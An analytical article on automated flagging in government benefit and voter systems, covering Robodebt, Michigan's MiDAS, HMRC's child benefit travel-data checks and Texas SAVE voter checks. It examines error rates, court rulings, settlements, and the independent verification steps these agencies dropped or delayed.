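Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover public money from people who were not entitled to it. They expected the wider budget package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials argued that averaging was an established practice and a last resort, and that it used the best available evidence when a person had not taken the chance to provide better evidence. Anyone who disagreed could correct the figures or seek a review. Scott Morrison took the proposal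 to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. He still described averaging as a longstanding practice in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

Part of this argument is sound. An agency cannot cancel a debt every time the debtor ignores a letter, and sometimes an employer has closed and no payslips survive. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the older, more careful use of averaging had apparently produced few overestimates and few, if any, complaints.

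Under Robodebt, however, the department had mostly stopped checking with employers, so averaging was not a last resort. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Royal Commission also rejected the argument that giving people a chance to reply fixed the scheme's legal problem. The proposal had included that chance from the start, and DSS lawyers had still warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

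Holmes also questioned the expected savings. A discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most promising files from each of the earlier years, so the remaining matches were probably less valuable.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside some Robodebts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts as the tribunal directed but continued to average other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so later appellants could not easily find out that others had won with the same argument.

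In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme's business rules and concluded that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Software could pass such a test by correctly dividing A$26,000 by 26, even if the person had not earned A$1,000 every fortnight. DSS officials had also given him the 2014 legal advice and falsely told him that the department had since changed the proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns. Ministers later cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

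### The court case and the settlements

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. A woman named Masterton brought the first case. The department used other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The department would have needed to show that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income throughout the period her employer had reported.

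The second case was Amato's. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and eight days later the court made orders in her favour with the government's consent. The orders included a declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government also conceded that the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful, The Canberra Times reported. Because the government conceded, the court did not have to decide the case in a contested hearing.

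The government had by then asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (Justice Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Some of the flags pointed to real overpayments, but averaging could not distinguish them from the rest. The settlement Justice Beach approved has a category for people whose debts, when the department recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered.

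In 2020 the government promised to refund the debts it had collected through averaging and cancel those still outstanding. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action tried to appeal against the first settlement, and the parties negotiated another.

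Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, on top of the earlier payments and refunds. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which put the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a notice updated in October 2026.

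### The sealed chapter

Holmes kept one chapter of her report sealed to avoid prejudicing later court cases. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the government released it in March 2026, once the investigations she had recommended were complete. In the chapter, she referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

That commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The version that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell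 or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations in the published part of its report. It asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit these systems. None of the recommendations expressly requires an agency to check a data match against a separate source before it raises a debt. The Amato orders largely address this for fortnightly income, but they do not cover a program that compares two other records and draws a different conclusion.

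## MiDAS: automatic fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue fraud findings without human review. Two years before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the agency was already spreading people's wages evenly over weeks in which they may not have worked. It went further than the Australian scheme by treating an unexplained mismatch as proof that the claimant had lied.

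The state had reasons to want such a system. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3% in the recession after the 2008 crisis. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, to advise on fraud detection and manage the project.

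### From a mismatch to a seized refund

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out several claimants' cases step by step in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received benefits from March to June 2014.

The agency detected a discrepancy in Cole's earnings for 13 of those weeks, and an employee opened a case. On February 12, 2015, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen email and 14 if they used paper. Cole did not answer. On February 26 her case went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. The name beside each change was "batch", the label for steps the software took by itself.

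According to the notice dated the next day, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks, and the agency had overpaid her by $362 each week, or $4,706 in total. The penalty was four times that amount, $18,824.

A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a letter demanding the money, the penalty and interest. If she did not pay, it sent requests to the state and the Internal Revenue Service to intercept her tax refunds. If the refunds were too small, the agency garnished her wages.

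Cole testified that she learned of the accusation only in 2016, from a statement of debt. The finding against her may still have been right. The same court noted in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022) that someone had logged into her account frequently during the period, and she admitted fraud during her bankruptcy in 2017. But the agency had only a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire when it made the finding.

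### Silence as proof of intent

To conclude that a mismatch is fraud, an investigator has to establish that the claimant was overpaid, knew it, and meant to deceive. Wage records can help establish the overpayment, but they provide almost no evidence of what she knew, and MiDAS was not programmed to determine that.

Under the agency's rule, if a claimant failed to answer the questionnaire in time, the software recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

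The form made a useful answer unlikely. Unlike the agency's earlier questionnaires, it gave no facts about the allegation and no warning that silence would lead to a fraud finding. CSG had recommended making it clear that the form concerned fraud and stating the sums at stake, and the agency did neither. (CSG was no champion of claimants. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".)

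Failing to reply was poor evidence that someone owed a debt in Robodebt, and it is even weaker evidence that someone lied, because honest and dishonest people are both likely to miss a letter sent to an old address. Michelle Davison's case shows how little the agency did to rule out a missed letter. It mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint in October 2014, and in November the post office returned a later notice sent to the same address as undeliverable. She phoned in December with her new address. The agency never resent the questionnaire, but it issued another fraud finding in January. She says she first heard of it when the agency took her federal tax refund. She appealed late and won in 2017.

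FAST argued in court that the agency had treated a failure to respond as fraud before the company became involved. If so, the software applied an old rule much faster and to many more files, some dating back to 2007.

The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

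### Identical wages every week

Cole's identical weekly earnings appear to come from what the court called income spreading. Employers reported wages quarterly, but a claimant's eligibility for benefits was assessed weekly. MiDAS divided each quarter's total among the weeks in that quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual income.

Averaging wages over a quarter rather than a year could still make pay from before a layoff look like hidden income in a person's first weeks on benefits. People claim unemployment benefits because they have just lost a job, and few lose it on the last day of a quarter.

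CSG had recommended spreading wages only when the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible information. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's use of averaging to show that someone had worked in a particular week.

### Replies that MiDAS could not read

Some people answered the agency and still received a fraud finding. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed in his form, but staff scanned faxes into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, so the software had no record of his reply. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015.

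Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, and it denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS came online that October and issued a fraud finding against him anyway. At the hearing, the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. The Detroit Free Press found his case among state records it obtained under a freedom of information law. Its article, reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, also describes a fault in the transfer of files from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe.

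The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the transfer had failed. The evidence comes from judges' decisions and two CSG reports, one of which noted that the original documents for transferred cases were often no longer available. These sources establish that records went missing, but not how many.

Checking MiDAS again would not have exposed these errors, because the gap was in MiDAS itself. Judges found them because claimants brought their own copies to the hearing. In April 2014, one judge blamed "a glitch" in the new system, but the agency kept issuing automatic findings for another 15 months. Meanwhile, the checking shifted to hearings, where the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

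### What the error rates measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's first review. Staff re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, overturning 20,965 and upholding 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). News stories often cite the 93% alongside the total of about 53,600 fraud cases from those two years, but the state had not yet reviewed the rest of those cases.

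The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the complete review that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and separated those the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 93% overturned | 22,427 computer-only findings in the first review |
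| 85% overturned | 40,195 computer-only findings in the complete review |
| 44% overturned | 22,589 findings that the computer began and an investigator then handled |
| 70% overturned | All 62,784 findings in the complete review |
| 8% upheld | Fraud findings that claimants appealed to a judge |

The 8% comes from the state's auditor general and has a different denominator from the 93%, so the two figures are not complements. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't. Judges dismissed 64% of the appealed cases and sent another 22% back to the agency, so most never ended in a ruling that the claimant was innocent. Judges also upheld the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud.

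An overturned fraud finding does not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency said that most of these people had received benefits they should not have had, but had not intended fraud. If that is right, MiDAS may have been fairly precise at detecting overpayments, even though its precision for fraud was 15% in the complete review of computer-only findings.

A few months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These reasons call for some caution because the agency was describing its own mistakes. It attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. In those cases, it reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so nobody may ever have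 learned whether there was an overpayment.

### What an investigator added

Investigators may account for some of the drop in the error rate from 85% to 44%. But the agency did not send them cases at random, and the cases it sent may have had better evidence from the start. Even with an investigator, more than two in five findings were found to be wrong on review.

One reason is that staff applied the same rules as the software. In Davison's case, employees' names appear beside every step but one, yet the result was still a finding of fraud, because she hadn't answered a questionnaire she says she never received. An employee who opened such a file would see a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire, and the agency's rule already treated that combination as fraud.

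The reasons for the 6,872 reversals give a better idea of what a reviewer needs. In 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% they considered documents that had arrived after the original decision. For the averaged wages, a careful reader of the file might have noticed that a claimant's pay was the same to the cent every week and suspected that the figures didn't come from a payroll. But only the employer or the claimant could supply the real figures. Rereading the file might have been enough in the 5% of reversals where the agency found no overpayment.

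It is also unclear how much reviewing the staff did. An agency official testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But her file has "batch" beside the final steps, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

CSG had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then accept or reject, but the agency did not adopt this safeguard. Even this arrangement would have made it easier to agree with MiDAS, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one.

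### The settlements and *Bauserman*

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit by the United Auto Workers and others. Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* reported that the agreement included safeguards to give claimants notice of an accusation and time to respond. The state also halted collection on findings from the MiDAS period, and after the full review it began refunding $20.8 million.

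In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court considered whether people could claim damages for losses that a refund does not undo, such as a bankruptcy or a lost home.

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed online and on time, but the hearing office sent the appeal back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. The agency reviewed the information he had submitted only after taking the refund. It then declared its findings "null and void" and returned his money.

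The court held, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied here. The court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. Two dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a right to damages, and the third would have kept an older test and denied damages under it.

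In the federal case, however, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

Three months after the *Bauserman* ruling, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had accused, about 8,100 were on the lawyers' list of those eligible for a share, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023). About 3,200 had joined the settlement by the time a judge gave final approval in January 2024, Bridge Michigan reported.

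This was because a 2019 ruling in the same case gave claimants six months to act from the first time the agency took their money. Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015, so the settlement covered only people whose first seizure came on or after March 9 of that year. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 was too late, even if the agency garnished her wages until 2016. The deadline also excluded Karl Williams, one of the three plaintiffs named in the suit.

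### The pandemic backlog

Five years after it stopped automatically accusing people of fraud, the agency paid out billions of dollars with too little checking. In April 2020 its leaders presented the governor's office with a choice between paying benefits quickly and limiting the risk of overpayment, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). There was a good case for speed, since people who had suddenly lost their wages could not wait months for an investigator. The auditor general estimated the resulting overpayments at $3.9 billion. A later audit, which Bridge Michigan also covered, put payments to ineligible or potentially ineligible people at $10.2 billion.

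The final audit identified more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, including claims in the names of prisoners and dead people (WKAR, *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023). Checking claims against prison and death records could have flagged many of them before the agency paid them.

Other cases needed an investigator, and the agency fell far behind on them. In December 2022 it had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. In a sample that the auditors examined, investigators had not tried to recover money or penalties in 96.7% of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports 162 people charged, 90 convictions and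 more than $90 million recovered.

It is unclear how much the ban on automatic findings contributed to the backlog. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed part of it on MiDAS, which could not process many kinds of fraud specific to the federal pandemic programs.

The agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of the open cases, or roughly 640,000. Many of those claims were probably attempted fraud, and withholding payment saved money. But any honest claimant among them was waiting for a decision. If 200 investigators each closed 10 cases a day, they would need 400 working days to clear 800,000, even with no new flags. If someone had to check every flag before the agency paid, an eligible person at the back of that queue would go without income for more than a year and a half.

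## UK child benefit: a check that was in the pilot and dropped at rollout

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, was about to expand an anti-fraud scheme but did not have enough experienced investigators. It used temporary staff and postponed an early check that it thought too difficult for them. Thousands of parents then lost their child benefit because a computer match wrongly suggested that they had emigrated. The main account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. HMRC had run the scheme with the check a year earlier, so its figures allow a comparison of results with and without the check, which is not possible for Robodebt or MiDAS, although other parts of the scheme also changed.

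HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must live in the UK, with some exceptions, and payments may stop after eight weeks abroad. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving payments for years. HMRC originally estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year.

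### What the travel data could show

Airlines send the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, details of their passengers before international flights. Under the scheme, HMRC gives the Home Office a list of claimants, and the Home Office returns the names of those who seem to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Each returned name is a flag from the upstream system, the Home Office's matching, to the downstream agent, HMRC.

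The Home Office told HMRC that these data could not establish residence by themselves and were only a starting point for enquiries. They record that someone was due to travel, but people miss flights and cancel trips. The UK does not collect border data on people who leave, and its data on arrivals were not available on the systems the Home Office used to share data. The matching also covered only flights at first, so a family that flew to France and took the ferry home appeared not to have returned.

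Parents described several such errors to the Northern Irish news site The Detail. In The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, one woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never took because the wedding she planned to attend was cancelled. Tina Pearson, a single mother in Yorkshire, was recorded as having moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there, so the record may have belonged to someone else. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin. The Home Office correctly recorded her departure but had no record of her return, because nobody checks passports at the Irish land border.

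Asking the Home Office again would have produced the same answer in all of these cases. HMRC needed evidence from another source, and already had some.

### The pilot's payroll check

In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC first removed 79 of them for reasons such as a claimant's death or government service overseas. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone had evidently kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and went on paying.

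The PAYE check was independent verification, because a missing return flight has no effect on an employer's payroll. It also took some judgement, because occupational pensions appear in PAYE too and can be paid to someone living abroad. Staff had to watch for gaps in pay, international employers and company directors, since PAYE entries in these cases are weaker evidence of living in the UK.

The payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. It could not help the self-employed, who are not in PAYE, or people living on benefits. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, these two groups make up most of the cases.

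HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending first. But the result also means that HMRC stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible families even with the check in place. The American act of 1988 would have required an agency to verify each match and give notice before suspending payments.

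HMRC initially reported that the pilot had removed 2,600 people from child benefit and saved £17 million, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The National Audit Office later put the figures at 2,245 people and about £15 million. That is about 14% fewer people, and The Detail reports that HMRC later overturned the same share of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal.

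### Moving the check to the end

HMRC planned to staff the rollout with people from its tax credits work, who were used to compliance cases, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start of a case and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

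HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told a Treasury Committee hearing that HMRC had dropped the check to streamline the operation as it grew, and that staff had wrongly judged that this would have no material effect (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026).

Officially, HMRC still had a payroll check. But it suspended payments when it opened an enquiry, so a check at the end could only reverse a suspension already in place.

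HMRC could probably have used a simplified version of the check from the start, despite its shortage of experienced staff. After complaints mounted in October, it trained the new staff to do a version less thorough than the pilot's, and by mid-November it had used the results to restore 5,327 payments. It also ran a basic payroll check before opening about 370 cases at the end of October.

A cross-government board that reviews data sharing approved the rollout without hearing about the change. HMRC had shown it the pilot's results in April, changed the process in May and asked for approval in June, so the board relied on results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to follow. No rule required HMRC to report the change, because the board was responsible only for the sharing of data, not for what HMRC did with it afterwards.

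HMRC has stressed that its staff, not a computer, decided to suspend each payment. But without the payroll records, they had little evidence of where a claimant lived except the travel data. The early checks that HMRC kept, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation, did not show where most claimants lived.

HMRC also made it harder for many families to prove their case. It had learned in the pilot that it needed more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. It therefore sent a 14-page form with 73 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. HMRC had not tested the form, and it believes most people in the rollout received it.

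### A five-year window

The Home Office also extended its search for absences from the previous 12 months in the pilot to the previous five years in the rollout. The data-sharing agreement permitted this, but HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing had seemed wrong.

A steady match rate gave little reassurance, because the rate can stay the same while the evidence behind the flags gets worse. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 claimants match in both years. In the first year, all 20 have an apparent absence within the past 12 months. In the second, 10 of the 20 have only a missing return flight from three years ago, which is much weaker evidence of where they live now. Checking the travel dates would have revealed the change.

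Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back in 2023 for a five-day trip with his family. The Detail reported that he received a letter in October 2025 saying HMRC had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. He works at Tesco, so two years of payroll records would probably have cleared him. The longer window also made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad. So HMRC had postponed the payroll check just as the flags were becoming less reliable.

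The problem with Northern Ireland was in the data from the beginning, but the pilot did not reveal it. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to show a pattern. In the rollout, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland and found 744 eligible, or 90%. If the pilot's flags there were wrong about as often, some 126 of the 140 were mistaken. That would be obvious in a regional breakdown but would hardly affect the national figures.

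HMRC opened a few hundred cases a week in August and early September, then sped up. It noticed in mid-October that removing the payroll check was causing trouble, according to *Child Benefit*, a written answer by Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026). The National Audit Office's weekly figures show HMRC opened 5,240 cases in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, after 23,794 suspensions.

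### Why the ineligible share fell

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match HMRC had investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. The figures are as of April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
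| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

(The pilot's payroll check removed 13% here and 12% earlier because this table leaves out the 79 people whom HMRC had removed for other reasons.)

HMRC went on paying the 527 people whom the check cleared in the pilot. In the rollout, it moved the check to a later stage, so it stopped paying the 5,327 people who were eventually cleared and had to restore their money afterwards. The fall from 54% to 38% does not measure this harm. Both percentages include the people whom the check cleared, so doing it later should not by itself have changed them.

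An upfront check would have spared only a minority of the more than 14,000 eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended. If the pilot's stricter version had cleared 13% of the rollout's matches, it would have prevented about 3,000 wrongful suspensions. The simplified version would have prevented at least 5,327. These are rough estimates, because some parents who proved their case by phone in October would also have passed a payroll check. Most of the remaining families needed a letter before their payments stopped.

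HMRC says the fall happened because it became more lenient. From late October it let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and its simplified payroll check gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. The National Audit Office thinks the phone calls probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, HMRC may have accepted some people whom it would have found ineligible in the pilot.

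This is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it. The five-year window would also have lowered the share of ineligible people by adding old trips to the flags. The long form could have raised that share if eligible parents gave up on the questions. HMRC made all of these changes and changed its staff within a few months, and it assigned none of the changes at random. A cleaner test would have sent half of one batch of matches through the old process and half through the new one.

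HMRC counted people who did not reply as ineligible, so neither percentage directly measures the flags' precision. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimant had not responded to any letter or call and was therefore "deemed to have left the country". HMRC's count of ineligible people rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, and many of those 9,600 probably never answered.

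A failure to reply was better evidence here than in Robodebt, where the letters often concerned benefits that people had stopped receiving years before. A parent living in the UK is likely to notice when a regular payment doesn't arrive. An internal HMRC document, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, said one reason to suspend payments first was that it would prompt people to get in touch. This worked with Pearson, who had ignored her letter as a scam until her benefit didn't come. But to get this evidence, HMRC withheld money from families who were entitled to it.

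HMRC could not calculate how long those families waited on average. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short until HMRC paid the arrears. By April 2026 HMRC had also paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people.

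HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had originally expected to save about £128 million in the first year, from more than twice as many ineligible claims.

### How many families lost their benefit wrongly

Published counts of the eligible families range from 2,500 to 17,048. The best current figure, about 14,400 of roughly 23,800 (60%), comes from a September letter to the Treasury Committee by Marks (2026). The letter uses data up to July 27 and also restates the earlier monthly counts.

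| End of month | Eligible families, as first reported | As HMRC later restated it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |

The numbers rise down each column because HMRC was still working through the cases. The two columns differ because HMRC had mistakenly recorded cases that it had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter that Marks sent in March. That letter put the number of eligible families at 13,700. The total kept rising as HMRC closed the last cases and reversed some of its decisions.

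The National Audit Office gave a much lower figure when it announced its findings in June, saying that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. This appears to be the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry. The figure leaves out the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too. The two groups total 14,156, close to HMRC's own count for that April.

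The early reports also made the flags look less accurate than they were. By the end of November HMRC had found only 4.3% of the claimants ineligible, because parents living in the UK had a reason to reply quickly and people who had emigrated did not. HMRC's public statement that autumn was too optimistic. It was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*, and an internal document seen by The Detail predicted that 64% would be ineligible. By July 2026 the figure was 39%.

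### The restart of March 2026

HMRC resumed opening new cases in March 2026, with the payroll check restored at the start of the process. It also checks its own records for people who remain eligible under international agreements and drops cases in which the child was born after the absence. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its matching. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland.

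The family now gets a letter and a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. If nobody replies, HMRC stops the payments and waits another month before deciding whether to end the benefit. It asks for bank statements and travel tickets, but no longer for letters from a school and a doctor. A self-employed parent who never sees HMRC's letters can still lose the benefit, because the payroll check does not cover her and HMRC still treats no reply as grounds for ending a claim.

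HMRC opened no more than 50 new cases a week at first and 100 from late April, while a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. By July 27 it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and it found almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% found ineligible in the first rollout. The comparison is early, because five in six cases were still open, and the ineligible share in the first rollout changed a great deal as the slower cases closed.

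Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast for its first five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering using travel data from a longer period, which it had previously done by mistake. It says it would exclude absences from before a family's claim began and avoid investigating the same person twice for the same trip.

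## US citizenship checks of voters: a second source consulted late

In October 2025 Texas sent its counties the names of 2,724 registered voters who might not be US citizens. The state's own driver-licence agency had proof of citizenship for some of them. Texas did not ask that agency to check the whole list until May 2026, after counties had already cancelled some registrations. Whereas HMRC had put off its payroll check because it lacked experienced staff, Texas delayed partly because officials expected to learn nothing new from the licence files.

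### What SAVE can confirm

The names came from Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Government agencies have used it since 1986 to check the status of noncitizens who apply for public benefits. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. Two months later DHS launched a modified version that also searched Social Security records and let states check many people at once (U.S. Supreme Court, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). States made about 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026, according to a government figure quoted in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026).

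A state uploads identifying details to SAVE, such as a voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends the voter's recorded citizenship status back to DHS. The state then receives either a confirmation that the voter is a citizen or a request to try again with more information. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the state must contact the voter and ask for proof.

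A flag from SAVE means only that the system failed to confirm someone's citizenship. That can happen to a citizen when one of the combined records is out of date. For example, a woman may get her Social Security number as a permanent resident, then later become a citizen and register to vote. If nobody updates her Social Security file, it will still describe her as a noncitizen, which was correct when the file was made. One of the people who challenged the modified system in court, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana, showed that her Social Security record had this problem.

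Old records are more useful for clearing voters than for accusing them. Few people lose their citizenship, so a ten-year-old copy of a US passport is still good evidence, whereas a ten-year-old green card proves little about someone's status today. Texas relied on the weaker kind in 2019, when it flagged about 98,000 people because they had told the licence agency that they were not citizens. At least 25,000 of those flags were wrong simply because of a mix-up between two state offices, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties removed 14 voters from the rolls in citizenship review* (2019).

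### Thirty days to reply

Texas compared its whole list of more than 18 million voters with SAVE and passed the 2,724 flags to the counties to investigate. The Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025) describes the procedure. The county sends each flagged voter a notice, and the voter can stay registered by presenting proof of citizenship. If the county receives no response in 30 days, it cancels the registration. The voter can restore it immediately by showing proof at an elections office or polling place.

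The announcement encouraged "rigorous investigations", but a county could cancel a registration without learning anything about the voter beyond the original flag. In 2019 one Texas county cancelled two voters' registrations before the 30 days had passed because the post office had returned their notices as undeliverable.

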